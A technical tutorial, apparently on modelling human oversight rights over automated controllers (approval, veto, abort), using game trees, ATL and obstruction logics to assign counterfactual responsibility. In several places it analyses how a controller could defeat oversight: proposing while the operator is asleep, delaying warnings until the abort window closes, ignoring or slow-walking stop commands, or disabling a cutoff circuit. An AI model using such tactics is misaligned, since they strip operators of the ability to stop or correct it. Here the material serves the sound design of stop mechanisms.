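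If the controller chooses when to propose, it can wait until the operator is asleep, so the modeller should let the controller, rather than chance, move at DELIVERY. This doesn't change the operator's win sets, because rule 3 is the same for chance and other agents. But the controller can now force the action from START under a veto right, though not under an approval right, where the action still needs the operator's yes.

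### Asking before, after or at the same time

An approval normally follows a proposal, but the operator can also give it in advance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and developers can relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. One way to relax them is a *standing authorisation*, in which the operator decides first and the controller then acts without asking again:

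```
GRANT (operator moves)
 ├─ withhold ───> LOCKED   no harm
 └─ authorise ──> READY    (controller moves)
                   ├─ hold ──> HELD   no harm
                   └─ act ───> HARM
```

This tree assumes that the controller cannot act without the authorisation and that the operator cannot withdraw it. If the operator could still intervene after READY, the tree would need another decision point for the operator.

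In a third arrangement, both agents choose at once, as in the previous section's table, where the controller attempts or holds while the operator allows or blocks. Shi's rules for win sets assume that one agent moves at each point. Naumov and Tao use a more general rule that covers simultaneous moves. A point belongs to win_a(X) if a has an action that guarantees the next point is already in the set, whatever the others do at the same moment. When only one agent's action affects the next point, this rule reduces to rules 2 and 3.

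In all three arrangements, with all messages arriving, each agent can stop the action from the start and neither can force it. If the action happens, both are therefore counterfactually responsible for it. The arrangements differ in who is responsible when the action does *not* happen:

| What happened | Proposal first | Authorisation first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action happened | both | both | both |
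| The operator said no | operator | nobody | nobody |
| The operator did not say no, but the controller held | nobody | controller | nobody |

In the first column, "the operator said no" means that the operator refused an actual proposal. They could have guaranteed the action by saying yes, so they are responsible for the action not happening. An operator who withholds a standing authorisation is not responsible in this sense, because the controller might have held anyway. When both choose at once, neither can guarantee the action, so nobody is responsible for its absence. An outcome for which no single agent is responsible is called a *responsibility gap*.

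Shi makes the same comparison using Montana's clemency procedure. A court had sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years for murder, and his lawyer petitioned for clemency in 2014. The rules required the Board to decide first, so a Governor who rejected a petition the Board had recommended was alone responsible for Beach's staying in prison.

Now suppose the Governor decides first and the Board second, with clemency still needing both. A Governor who refuses is no longer counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment, since the Board might have refused too. If the Governor agrees and the Board then refuses, the Board is responsible. The order doesn't affect responsibility for a release, because each could have prevented it.

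In the running case, the Board corresponds to the controller, the Governor to the operator and the release to the action. Putting the Governor's decision first turns approval after a proposal into a standing authorisation. Under the counterfactual test, a Governor who refuses first is not responsible, because at that stage the Governor could not have *guaranteed* a release. This may seem too generous, since the refusal makes release impossible. A test based on seeing to it that Beach stays in prison would give a different answer.

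### What the operator gains by answering second

The order of moves can affect what the operator can force from the start if there are several possible proposals, but not if there is only one. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, shows why with an example in which two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. If they choose at the same time, each controls only the colour of their own shirt. If the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing, they can also make sure that the shirts match, because they can follow the rule "wear whatever colour the other person wears", even though they have the same two shirts to choose from.

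An operator gets the same advantage from seeing the proposal. Suppose, in an invented variant, that the controller will propose either a payment the company owes or a fraudulent one, and that the operator can tell them apart. An operator who answers afterwards can follow the rule "approve the legitimate payment, refuse the fraudulent one", which guarantees that no fraud occurs and that the legitimate payment goes through if the controller proposes it. An operator who gives or withholds a single standing authorisation for both payments, or who chooses at the same moment as the controller, has to either risk the fraud or block the legitimate payment.

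The *Singapore Consensus* also lists batch review as a form of oversight. The operator can lose the same power in batch review if the screen has only two buttons, "approve all" and "refuse all". A modeller should then give the operator those two moves, however many items are in the batch. If the operator can tick items individually, each combination of ticks is a separate move.

When an AI and its operator choose simultaneously, the operator can approve a harmful action and still not be responsible for it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI has an action ready and chooses whether to "play" it or "ask". At the same time, a human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee" without seeing the AI's choice. If the AI plays, the action goes ahead and the human cannot override it, so the human's choice has an effect only if the AI asks.

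In that model, overseeing leads to an action drawn at random from a distribution. To simplify, suppose that overseeing always replaces a harmful action with a safe one:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | harm | harm |
| **AI asks** | harm | no harm |

Suppose the AI asks, the human trusts and harm follows. If the human chose without seeing the AI's move, they are not counterfactually responsible, because the AI might have played and so no human move guaranteed safety. If they had seen the question before choosing to trust, they would have been responsible, because overseeing would then have guaranteed safety. The modeller therefore needs to find out whether the operator answers an actual request or sets a preference in advance that the system may or may not consult.

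### A veto that somebody can override

Some refusals are not final. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, draw the procedure for passing a law under the US Constitution as a tree with seven points:

```
n0 (Congress moves)
 ├─ reject ──> n1   no law
 └─ pass ────> n2   (President moves)
                ├─ sign ──> n3   law
                └─ veto ──> n4   (Congress moves)
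                             ├─ drop ──────> n5   no law
                             └─ override ──> n6   law
```

The win sets are:

| Agent | Can force a law from | Can force "no law" from |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | n0, n2, n3, n4, n6 | n0, n1, n4, n5 |
| President | n2, n3, n6 | n1, n5 |

(In the paper, the list of points from which Congress can force a law leaves out n3, but the paper's own definition includes it.)

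Congress can force either result from the start. To get a law, it passes the bill and overrides any veto. The President can force "no law" only at n1 and n5, where the bill has already failed. At n2, when the bill reaches the President, the only result the President can force is a law, by signing, because Congress may override a veto.

This leads to odd verdicts. A President who signs a bad bill is not counterfactually responsible for the law, since a veto might not have stopped it. A President who vetoes a bill that Congress then drops is responsible for its failure, because signing would have made it law. Congress is responsible too, because it could have overridden the veto.

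In the tree, Congress is a single agent that can always override a veto. But an override takes a two-thirds majority in each House, which Congress often lacks. If the modeller knows that Congress doesn't have the votes, n4 should have only the branch to n5, which makes the President's veto final. The President can then force "no law" from n2, and is counterfactually responsible for a law that they sign. The verdict therefore depends on whether Congress has the votes to override, as well as on the written procedure.

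In the American colonies of Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut, the Assembly could pass a bill, and the English King had an absolute veto over it. The tree has the same shape as the running case, with the Assembly as controller and the King as operator. In the other ten colonies, a Governor appointed by the King also had an absolute veto. Each party could guarantee from the start that a bill would fail, but none could guarantee that it would pass.

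| Procedure | Who can force a law from the start? | Who can block one from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Congress | Congress |
| Three colonies | nobody | Assembly, King |
| Ten colonies | nobody | Assembly, Governor, King |

A power stays in the model even if its holder never uses it. Naumov and Tao mention that the last English monarch to veto a bill of the English Parliament was Queen Anne, in 1707. Such disuse would not change the win sets, so if a veto has become unusable in practice, the modeller has to remove that move from the model.

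An override replaces the ending after "refuse" in the running case with a new point, OVERRIDE, where the controller either accepts the refusal or acts anyway. OVERRIDE is not in the operator's win set for safety, because the controller may act. REVIEW drops out of the set because neither of the operator's answers now guarantees a safe ending, and START drops out with it. Even an operator who approves is no longer counterfactually responsible, because refusing would not have guaranteed that the harm was prevented.

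The same happens if a manager has the override. Suppose the operator approves, the manager is never involved, and harm follows. The operator is not responsible, because the manager might have overruled a refusal, and the manager is not responsible, because the decision never reached them. Only the controller is responsible, because it could have held. For the operator's approval to carry responsibility under this test, the company has to make the operator's refusals final.

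### Rights as powers to exclude outcomes

Economists and philosophers modelled rights this way before anyone applied the method to automated systems. Peleg builds on a 1981 account by Gärdenfors, in which rights consist of what people can bring about. Peleg represents the exercise of rights by a *game form*, which lists the players, their strategies and the outcome of each combination of strategies, but not the players' preferences.

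An *effectivity function* summarises the powers in a game form. For every group of players, it lists the sets of outcomes within which the group can make the result fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), Moulin and Peleg introduced these functions in 1982 to study voting in committees. Forcing the result into a set is the same as ruling out everything outside it. In the running case, the smallest such sets are:

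- Controller: {HELD} and {REFUSED, HARM}.
- Operator: {HELD, REFUSED} and {HELD, HARM}.

The operator's power to block is the set {HELD, REFUSED}, which excludes HARM. The operator cannot choose between HELD and REFUSED, because the controller decides whether to make a proposal.

Peleg proves that a game form exists for a given list of powers exactly when the list meets two conditions. First, a group that can force the result into a set can also force it into any larger set. Second, if two groups with no member in common can each force the result into a set, together they can force it into the overlap of those sets. The second condition, like STIT's independence axiom, rules out a list in which a controller can always execute and an operator can always block.

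*Coalition logic* expresses these powers as formulas. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, writes ⟨C⟩φ for "group C can guarantee φ". The basic version covers one round of moves. For procedures with several rounds, Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, adds a way to express what a group can guarantee by the end. In a finite tree, this is equivalent to Shi's win sets.

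A power to block is then

⟨O⟩¬action ∧ ¬⟨O⟩action

The operator can guarantee that the action does not happen, but cannot guarantee that it does. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, uses the member of a board that needs unanimous consent as an example. Any member can stop a motion, but no member can pass one alone. Wang combines the two questions in this formula to classify every agent's power over an issue into four types, all of which have already come up:

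| Can force it | Can block it | Wang's name | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | the operator at REVIEW; Congress from the start |
| yes | no | positive determination | an operator with a veto right at DELIVERY |
| no | yes | adverse determination | an operator with an approval right at DELIVERY; the King from the start |
| no | no | full inability | an operator with a veto right at START, when messages can fail; the President from the start |

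It helps to ask both whether each operator can force the action and whether they can stop it. Neither the King nor the President can force a bill through, but the King can stop any bill, while the President cannot stop one that Congress is determined to pass. Wang also proves that if one side has full control, everyone else together has full inability. So if the controller and the operator both seem to have full control over the same action at the same point, the model contains a mistake.

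The converse does not hold when agents choose simultaneously. If an operator can neither force nor block an action, the controller can't necessarily do both. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and neither can guarantee that the coins match or that they differ. Both players have full inability, even though together they could arrange either result.

An effectivity function describes what agents can do at a single point, so it does not settle who was responsible. In a small example from Pauly (2001) with the same structure as the running case, choosing simultaneously and taking turns have the same effectivity function. Yet an operator who refuses a proposal is responsible for the action not happening only when the agents take turns. The operator then reaches a later point, REVIEW, with more power than they had at the start.

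In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes power from two other aspects of a right, protocol and autonomy, and shows that an effectivity function captures everything relevant only under a certain condition. This is a practical reason for designers of approval systems to keep the whole game tree. A list of who can block what is useful for comparing designs, but an investigator will also need to know which options each party had and when.

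### Common encoding errors

Most mistakes in modelling these rights come from drawing the procedure as people describe it, without checking what the software does.

- *Leaving out inaction.* If the operator's only moves are yes and no, the model assumes that they always answer. A veto right then looks as secure as an approval right, even if the operator is often away from the screen.
- *Giving the operator a turn that the interface doesn't offer.* A message such as "47 files deleted" informs the operator but gives them nothing to decide. If the modeller adds a "refuse" branch there, the operator becomes responsible for harm that they only read about. An undo button may be a real move, but it belongs after the deletion, and it prevents the harm only if the files are still recoverable.
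- *Merging "did not answer" with "could not answer".* If REVIEW and AWAY become one point with all three moves, an operator who never received the request appears to have had the chance to refuse it.
- *Stopping the tree at "no".* A refusal is a safe ending only if nobody can override it and the controller cannot achieve the same thing another way. If the controller can split a refused payment of €10,000 into ten payments of €1,000 that need no approval, the tree has to continue after the refusal.
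- *Treating a general permission as a specific one.* An operator who clicked "always allow" last month made a choice at GRANT. Putting that click at REVIEW credits them with having seen this particular proposal, and with a chance to refuse it that they never had.

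## Encode abort rights: time limits, delays and whether the stop command is obeyed

Under an abort right, as under a veto right, the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing. But with an abort right, the action is already under way when the operator decides. The stop command may come too late or take too long to work, or the controller may ignore it. The model therefore has to include time and any move the controller can make after the command arrives.

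### The abort window

Suppose an action starts at step 0 and becomes irreversible at step n. A warning reaches the operator at step D. An abort takes L steps to work, so pressing the button at step t stops the action at step t + L. The stop must take effect before step n, which makes n − L − 1 the last useful step for pressing. The useful steps run from D to n − L − 1, and there are

n − L − D

of them, or none if that number is zero or negative.

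In a new variant of the running case, the controller starts a bank transfer without asking, and the operator can recall it until it settles. The assumptions are:

- At START the controller either holds or starts the transfer. It has no moves after that.
- The button does nothing before the warning. From step D onwards, the operator can press it or wait.
- Every press works after exactly L steps.
- A recall that takes effect before step n prevents all the harm, and a later one prevents none of it.

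Let the transfer settle at step 5 and let a recall take two steps, so n = 5 and L = 2.

| Operator presses at | Recall takes effect at | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | step 3 | no |
| step 2 | step 4 | no |
| step 3 | step 5 | yes |
| step 4 | step 6 | yes |

If the warning comes at step 1, the operator can prevent the harm by pressing stop at step 1 or 2. START and every point up to step 2 are therefore in the operator's win set for safety. An operator who lets both steps pass is counterfactually responsible for the harm, even if they press stop at step 3.

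If the warning comes at step 3, there are no useful steps, since 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. The operator cannot prevent the harm once the transfer has started, and so is not responsible for it, even if they ignored the warning. The controller is responsible in both cases because it could have held.

The second verdict depends on the button having no effect before the warning. If it worked from step 0, the operator could always press it immediately, and under the test this would count as a strategy that prevents the harm. The operator would then be responsible even though nobody had warned them. That strategy would also cancel every legitimate transfer, but this shows up only in a model that includes legitimate transfers and an operator who can't tell them apart from harmful ones.

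The verdict also depends on how ties are resolved. If a recall at step 5 counted as in time, the operator warned at step 3 would have one useful step and would be responsible. In the games in *Timed Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2010), either of two simultaneous events may take effect. Under that rule, a press at step 3 might work but can't guarantee safety, so the stricter formula is right unless the engineers know that the recall takes effect in a tie.

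The formula subtracts both L and D, so a warning that comes one step sooner helps exactly as much as a recall that works one step faster. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) reports a more general result: a controller whose commands take effect late is equivalent to one that observes the system's state late. D should also include the time people need to notice and understand the warning, and that time has to be measured.

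In practice all three numbers can vary. A designer who wants a guarantee has to assume the latest warning (D), the slowest stop (L) and the earliest point of no return (n). An investigator can use the actual D, because the warning has already appeared when the operator has to decide. But L and n are not yet settled then, so the investigator has to use their worst values. Suppose the warning comes at step 1 and a recall takes either two or four steps, depending on the bank. A press at step 1 then takes effect at step 3 or step 5. If step 5 is too late, the operator cannot guarantee safety and is not counterfactually responsible, even if the bank would have needed only two steps.

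### When harm accumulates

A transfer that settles all at once either causes the harm or doesn't, but many actions do damage gradually. Suppose instead that the controller sends one wrong payment of €1,000 at each step from 0 to 4, and that nobody can recover a payment after it is sent. The warning comes at step 1, and a stop still takes two steps.

The operator can't prevent harm altogether, since the first payment leaves before the warning. At best they press at step 1, the stop takes effect at step 3, and the payments at steps 0, 1 and 2 are lost. "Could the operator have prevented the harm?" now needs an amount:

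| Operator presses at | Money lost | Operator is counterfactually responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | €3,000 | nothing |
| step 2 | €4,000 | a loss of at least €4,000 |
| step 3 or later, or never | €5,000 | a loss of at least €4,000 and a loss of at least €5,000 |

In ATL, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G(loss ≤ €3,000) is true at step 1, while ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G(loss ≤ €2,000) is false. When the harm was all or nothing, pressing at step 2 was as good as pressing at step 1, but here the delay costs another €1,000.

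With equal payments, n − L − D is also the number of payments that the operator can stop. If the payments start at €1,000 and double each time, they total €31,000, and pressing at step 1 saves €24,000. A short window can therefore let the operator prevent much of the damage if most of it comes late.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, argue that a yes-or-no notion of harm is often inadequate in practice, for example when people want to choose the least harmful of several interventions. They also show that adding up each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive answers. A total loss of €4,000 could be four people losing €1,000 each or one person losing everything they have, so a modeller may need a separate limit for each person.

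Stopping can also do damage. If an operator halts a database migration halfway, the old and new databases may both be unusable. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) deals with such trade-offs by distinguishing harm from "strict harm". An event does not cause strict harm if the alternative would have been worse. In one of the paper's examples, a car's automated system follows a policy that leaves the driver, Bob, injured. The manufacturer can argue that the policy was justified because the alternative would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have prevented the collision if the system had alerted him. The window formula can be used to test his claim, because an alert would have helped only if enough time remained for him to react and for the car to respond.

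### Choosing a move and a waiting time

Counting steps forces the modeller to round. Suppose a transfer settles after 5 seconds, a recall takes 2.4 seconds and the warning comes after 2.5 seconds. The operator has a tenth of a second to press stop. If each step is one second, rounding both delays down leaves one useful step, and rounding them up leaves none. If the model has to use steps, rounding the delays L and D up and the settlement time n down is safer.

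Real-time models avoid rounding. They are usually based on a *timed automaton*, a graph of locations with one or more clocks that all run at the same speed. Conditions on the clocks can determine when a move is available or how long the system may stay in a location, and a move can reset a clock to zero. A *timed game* also assigns each move to an agent. The window formula still holds, but n − L − D is now a length of time, so the operator can usefully press from D until just before n − L.

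In Chatterjee and colleagues' version, both players propose a move and a waiting time in every round, and the move with the shorter wait takes effect. If the operator proposes to press after 1.2 seconds and the controller proposes to finish after 1.5 seconds, the press takes effect. They use a formula called "blame" to record whose move caused each change of state, but the term has no moral meaning here.

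Because players can choose how long to wait, a player could act after half a second, then after another quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever, so that a full second never passes. An operator could then "prevent" a harm due at one second without stopping anything. To rule this out, Chatterjee and colleagues let a player win only if time runs on without limit and the player achieves their aim, or if time stalls and the player made only finitely many of the moves.

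A strategy may work only if its timing is perfect. In one example, a player has to keep going round a loop to avoid a bad location, and has less time to spare on each round. The player can continue forever with perfect timing, or with errors that they can make as small as they like. But if every move may be off by some fixed amount, however small, the player eventually runs out of time. A human operator always makes some error of this kind, so a strategy that requires pressing stop at exactly 2.6 seconds should not count as preventive ability.

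Some stop commands can also arrive too early. Larsen and Zimmermann describe a model production line on which a box passes through four stages and a piston must push it off during the last one and not before. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each stage. One push command takes effect after 13 seconds and another after 22. Once the box enters the second stage, it reaches the last one after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves it after 24 to 30, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds, and the 22-second command works. If each stage can take 6 to 10 seconds, the box may have left after 18 seconds or may not arrive until 20, and no strategy guarantees success. An operator who may stop a crane only when it isn't holding a load over people has the same problem.

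Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve every such game if the number of commands waiting to take effect is unlimited. If the number is limited, an algorithm exists, although it can be very slow. An abort button usually needs only one pending command.

Timed versions of ATL put deadlines into the formulas. Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, give a checking method for one and build it into UPPAAL, a widely used tool for real-time systems. In this notation,

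⟨⟨O⟩⟩(¬harm U<5 stopped)

means that the operator can ensure that the action stops within five time units and that no harm occurs before then. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) shows how this relates to ordinary ATL, which results when every time interval runs from zero to infinity.

One agent can take away another's power by waiting. In a three-player example from Jensen and colleagues, player I waits at the first location until the clock passes 3, then moves the system to a location where it can stay forever, so player III never has any influence. A controller could do the same to an operator by withholding a warning until the abort window has closed. If the controller decides when the warning appears, the modeller should make D the controller's choice instead of a fixed number.

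An agent can also be responsible because it did not wait. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) gives the example of a plan in which two cars collide. The first car is passively responsible because it could have avoided the collision by waiting one step before it moved.

### Stopping as the removal of transitions

So far, aborting has been one of the operator's moves. Another approach treats it as a change to the model itself, in which the operator removes the transition that leads to harm. The idea comes from *sabotage games*, in which a "demon" deletes edges of a graph while a traveller tries to reach a goal. *Obstruction logic* gives the demon a limited budget and lets it block edges only temporarily. Each round goes as follows:

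1. The system is in some state, and every exit from that state has a cost.
2. The demon disables some of the exits. Their total cost may not exceed the budget, and at least one exit must stay open.
3. The traveller leaves by an open exit.
4. The disabled exits return, and the next round begins with the full budget.

For an abort right, the operator plays the demon and the controller the traveller. The formula ⟨†k⟩G¬harm means that an operator with budget k can block exits so that harm never occurs, whichever open exits the controller takes. Suppose a running action has two exits, "finish", which leads to harm and takes 1 unit of budget to block, and "halt", which is safe. With a budget of 1, the operator blocks "finish" and the controller has to halt. With a budget of 0, the operator cannot block "finish". If there were three harmful exits, each taking 1 unit to block, the operator would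 need a budget of 3. The budget is therefore a simple way to represent how many things one person can stop at once.

The rule that one exit must stay open is useful because it makes the modeller specify where the system goes when it stops. If "finish" is the only exit, the operator can't block it. A stop button prevents nothing if there is no safe way to halt, as may be the case with a car on a motorway or a patient on a ventilator.

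ATL's striking-out method also finds the safe states here, but with a different test for removing a state from the list. It removes a state if deleting all its exits to states off the list would cost more than the budget, or if the state has no exit to a state on the list. The same method works because edge deletion can be treated as an ordinary move. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* does this by making each state record the whole situation of the game, which can increase the number of states exponentially.

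*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks, so an exit may be open only at certain times, the traveller can wait before leaving, and a formula can start its own clock to measure a deadline. In the paper's case study, an attacker moves through a computer network with six states, three of which give full control of a server. One of these three also reveals the attacker's identity to the defender. With a budget of 3, but no less, the defender can block two side routes so that an attacker who gains control always goes on to reach the state that reveals their identity.

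The case study also measures its deadline from the wrong moment. Its stated goal is to identify any attacker within 3 time units of their gaining control of the server, but in the formula the 3 units run from the start of the game. If an attacker gains control at time 10, the deadline has already passed. The same mistake in an abort model would replace "within three seconds of the warning" with "within three seconds of the start".

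Cortes and colleagues assume that the defender always knows where the attacker is, and that an attack always succeeds along an open edge and always fails along a blocked one. For an operator, these assumptions mean perfect monitoring and a stop command that takes effect at once, so L and D are both zero. To include delays, the modeller has to add states between the command and its effect.

Modelling a stop command that works only some of the time requires probabilities. In *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic*, Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz (2025) ask whether a demon with a given budget can secure a result with at least a given probability, optionally within a given number of steps. A modeller can then ask whether the operator could have kept the system safe with a probability of 0.99. The ordinary test for "could have prevented it" requires certainty, so whoever sets the threshold has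 to decide whether 0.99 is enough.

Temporary blocking suits a pause button but not a power to close an account or delete a password. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) therefore lets the demon remove edges permanently, possibly long before the traveller gets near them. In the paper's example, a security engineer trusts a user with a server but not with its administration module, and removes the two transitions that lead there. The paper also introduces an "angel", who adds edges. If a user mistypes a password, the angel can add a way back to the login page but can't make the user take it. An operator who grants a standing authorisation is like the angel, since the controller may still choose to hold.

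### Granting and revoking powers

*Dynamic coalition logic* describes changes in who holds a power. According to *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014), logics of cooperation rarely discuss where an agent's powers come from, and it is unrealistic to assume that those powers never change. In this logic, each agent controls certain variables and can set them to true or false. In *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014), a control function assigns every variable to exactly one agent, and the program i ⇝p j transfers control of p from i to j. The program can run only if i controls p.

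In the running case, let p mean that the controller proceeds and e that the system is enabled. Harm occurs if both are true. The controller controls p and the operator controls e, so the operator can prevent the harm by setting e to false. After the transfer O ⇝e C, the controller controls both variables and the operator can no longer prevent the harm. If harm follows, the operator is still counterfactually responsible, because they could have prevented it before they gave e away.

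The operator can't take e back, since only its current holder can transfer it. This makes the logic poorly suited to modelling a right to seize control from a running system, unless the modeller lets the operator keep a variable such as e from the beginning.

*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds granting and revoking actions to ATL. The formula has(a, α) means agent a currently has action α. The update [φ : α → A]⁺ grants α to the agents in A in every state where φ is true, and [φ : α → A]⁻ takes it away. In the paper's example, two robots can carry an oxygen tank to a man called Bob either directly or across a warm balcony, which is bad for the tank. One robot can only move left, so they have to take the balcony route. Granting that robot "right" opens the direct route, and taking "left" from the other robot everywhere outside Bob's room closes the balcony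 route.

In this logic, if a revocation would leave an agent with no actions in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there. Revoking "proceed" from a controller that has no other action therefore has no effect. As in obstruction logic, the controller needs a "halt" action before the revocation can work.

The updates are also not moves by anyone in the model, so a formula can express what would follow if somebody revoked the controller's action, but not that the operator is able to revoke it. This suits a designer who wants to compare versions of a system. Galimullin and colleagues show that checking a given update is computationally easy, while finding out whether some update up to a given size achieves a goal is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

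### A stop command that the controller can ignore

Galimullin and colleagues also use revocation to model *social laws*, rules that prohibit certain actions in certain states. They test whether a law achieves its purpose by deleting the prohibited actions and checking the result. This is correct if the system makes those actions impossible. But if the law is only an instruction, the controller can still take them, so deleting them assumes that it will obey.

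The distinction can decide whether an operator has an abort right at all. Here is the running case with an abort right and a controller that receives the command:

```
START (controller moves)
 ├─ hold ───> HELD      no harm
 └─ start ──> RUNNING   (operator moves)
               ├─ wait ───> HARM
               └─ abort ──> COMMAND   (controller moves)
                             ├─ comply ──> STOPPED   no harm
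                             └─ ignore ──> HARM
```

The encoding assumes that the operator sees the action in time and that a compliant controller stops at once. The modeller deletes the branch where the controller ignores the stop command if a mechanism enforces the stop, but keeps it if the controller merely has a duty to stop.

| Point | Can the operator force a safe ending if the stop is enforced? | Can they if it is only a rule? |
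|---|---|---|
| START | yes | no |
| RUNNING | yes | no |
| COMMAND | yes | no |

The "ignore" branch works like the override of a refusal. It removes COMMAND from the operator's win set, and with it RUNNING and START. The operator then has no preventive ability, however clear the rule is. If harm occurs, only the controller is counterfactually responsible.

This result is uncomfortable when the operator watched the action and never pressed the stop button. Under the test, the operator is not responsible because the controller might have ignored the command, even if it has obeyed every command so far.

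An investigator who finds this too lenient can also ask what the operator could have done if the controller had followed the rule. In Galimullin and colleagues' notation, with "command" true only at COMMAND, the question is

[command : ignore → {C}]⁻ ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G¬harm

The formula is true at RUNNING, so the operator had the power to prevent the harm, provided the controller obeyed. The verdict should include that condition. A designer should not rely on the controller obeying, since a stop button must work when the controller is misbehaving.

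Whether "ignore" belongs in the tree depends on how the stop button is built. If the button sends a message to the program it is meant to stop, that program's code determines what happens next, so the branch should stay unless someone has shown that the code always stops. If the button cuts the power through a separate circuit, the branch can go, but the modeller must then check that the controller has no earlier move that disables the circuit. If the controller has such a move, START drops out of the operator's win set again, although RUNNING stays in as long as the circuit is intact.

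A controller may also obey too slowly. If the rule requires it to stop but lets it finish "critical operations" first, and the controller decides which operations are critical, L has no upper limit. The controller can then make n − L − D negative for any n and D, which leaves the operator no better off than if the controller ignored the command.

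## Model what the operator knows when the decision is made

Most of the operators described so far could see what they were deciding about. Real operators often can't, because a proposal may be too technical to follow or an alarm may sound without showing which machine is at fault. The operator may then have a move that would prevent the harm without knowing which move it is. Published definitions of responsibility differ on whether that counts as preventive ability.

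### Points that look the same

Two points in a tree are *indistinguishable* to an agent if, when at one, the agent cannot rule out being at the other. Each agent's points therefore fall into groups, which game theorists call *information sets*. A point that the agent always recognises forms a group of its own. A uniform strategy assigns one move to each group.

An agent must have the same moves at every point in a group, since different moves would let them tell the points apart. This rule helps catch encoding errors. If an interface shows an "undo" button only for reversible actions, the operator can tell these from irreversible ones, so the two belong in different groups.

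Information sets also let a game tree represent simultaneous choices. Baier and colleagues draw matching pennies this way. Player 1 chooses heads or tails first in the tree, but player 2's two decision points are in the same information set, so player 2 chooses without knowing what player 1 chose.

People can sometimes prevent harm without knowing the state. In the main example of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, the leaders of four communities visit a king. N carries 1 gram of poison and E carries 3, while W carries 3 grams of antidote and S carries 5. A gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 grams of either are fatal. N and E reach the king's cup first, and W and S don't see whether they add poison. If W adds the antidote and S adds nothing, the cup ends up with at most 3 grams of antidote or 1 gram of poison. W and S together therefore have a uniform strategy that saves the king.

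### A winning move that the operator cannot identify

In their paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, which settled a tied election to Northumberland County Council in 2017. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot see which is which, and Bob takes the left or the right one. If the long straw loses and Bob takes it, the ordinary win-set rules make him counterfactually responsible for losing, because he could have prevented it by taking the other straw. Naumov and Tao find this unacceptable because Bob had no way of knowing which straw to take.

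An operator can be in Bob's position. Here is an invented case:

```
START (chance moves)
 ├─ line A becomes dangerous ──> FAULT-A  (operator moves)
 │                                ├─ stop A ──> SAFE
 │                                └─ stop B ──> HARM
 └─ line B becomes dangerous ──> FAULT-B  (operator moves)
                                  ├─ stop A ──> HARM
                                  └─ stop B ──> SAFE
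```

Its assumptions are:

- The controller has already started both production lines and makes no further moves.
- Exactly one line becomes dangerous, and chance decides which.
- The same alarm sounds in both cases, so FAULT-A and FAULT-B are indistinguishable to the operator.
- The operator has time to stop only one line. Stopping neither always ends in harm, so the tree omits that move.

Suppose line A is the dangerous one, the operator stops line B, and somebody gets hurt.

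The operator knew that one of the two buttons would prevent the harm. In other words, at every point where they might have been, some move would have worked (∀∃). But knowing *how* to prevent it required a single move that would have worked at every such point (∃∀), and there wasn't one.

In *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information*, Naumov and Tao (2018) give a similar example from traffic. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car can avoid a collision either by accelerating or by slowing down, but which one works depends on the truck's speed, and the driver doesn't know it. The driver slows down when accelerating would have worked, and the vehicles collide. Naumov and Tao argue that a court would probably not hold the driver responsible. If a self-driving car made the same mistake after receiving the truck's exact speed by radio, it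 would be to blame, because it knew which move would work.

### Three definitions, two verdicts

Yazdanpanah and colleagues require the agent to have had a uniform strategy, but the strategy only has to succeed from the state the system was actually in. At FAULT-A, the strategy "stop A at both points" meets this test because it is uniform and leads to safety from that state. The operator is therefore responsible, even though the same strategy would have failed at FAULT-B.

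When an agent decides only once, the uniformity requirement does not change the result of this test, because the modeller can turn any winning move into a uniform strategy by prescribing it at the indistinguishable points too. Uniformity matters only from an earlier state, such as START, where both faults are still possible and no uniform strategy avoids harm in both cases. So the operator is responsible on every path that ends in harm, yet could not have guaranteed safety from the start. The link that Baier and colleagues proved between the investigator's answer and the designer's, using their own definition, therefore does not hold here.

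The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated aim, which is to hold a group responsible if it could have prevented the outcome "given their knowledge". The king's death doesn't expose the problem, because W and S had a strategy that works for every possible cup. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain that they judge as an "omniscient" observer outside the system, and they propose to add judges with limited knowledge later. A cautious judge would hold a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that the judge cannot rule out, and a credulous judge would do so if it is responsible in at least one. For example, if a log under a veto right records only "no reply", a cautious judge clears the operator, who may never have received the request, but a credulous judge doesn't. Adding these judges would account for what the investigator doesn't know, but not for what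 the operator didn't know.

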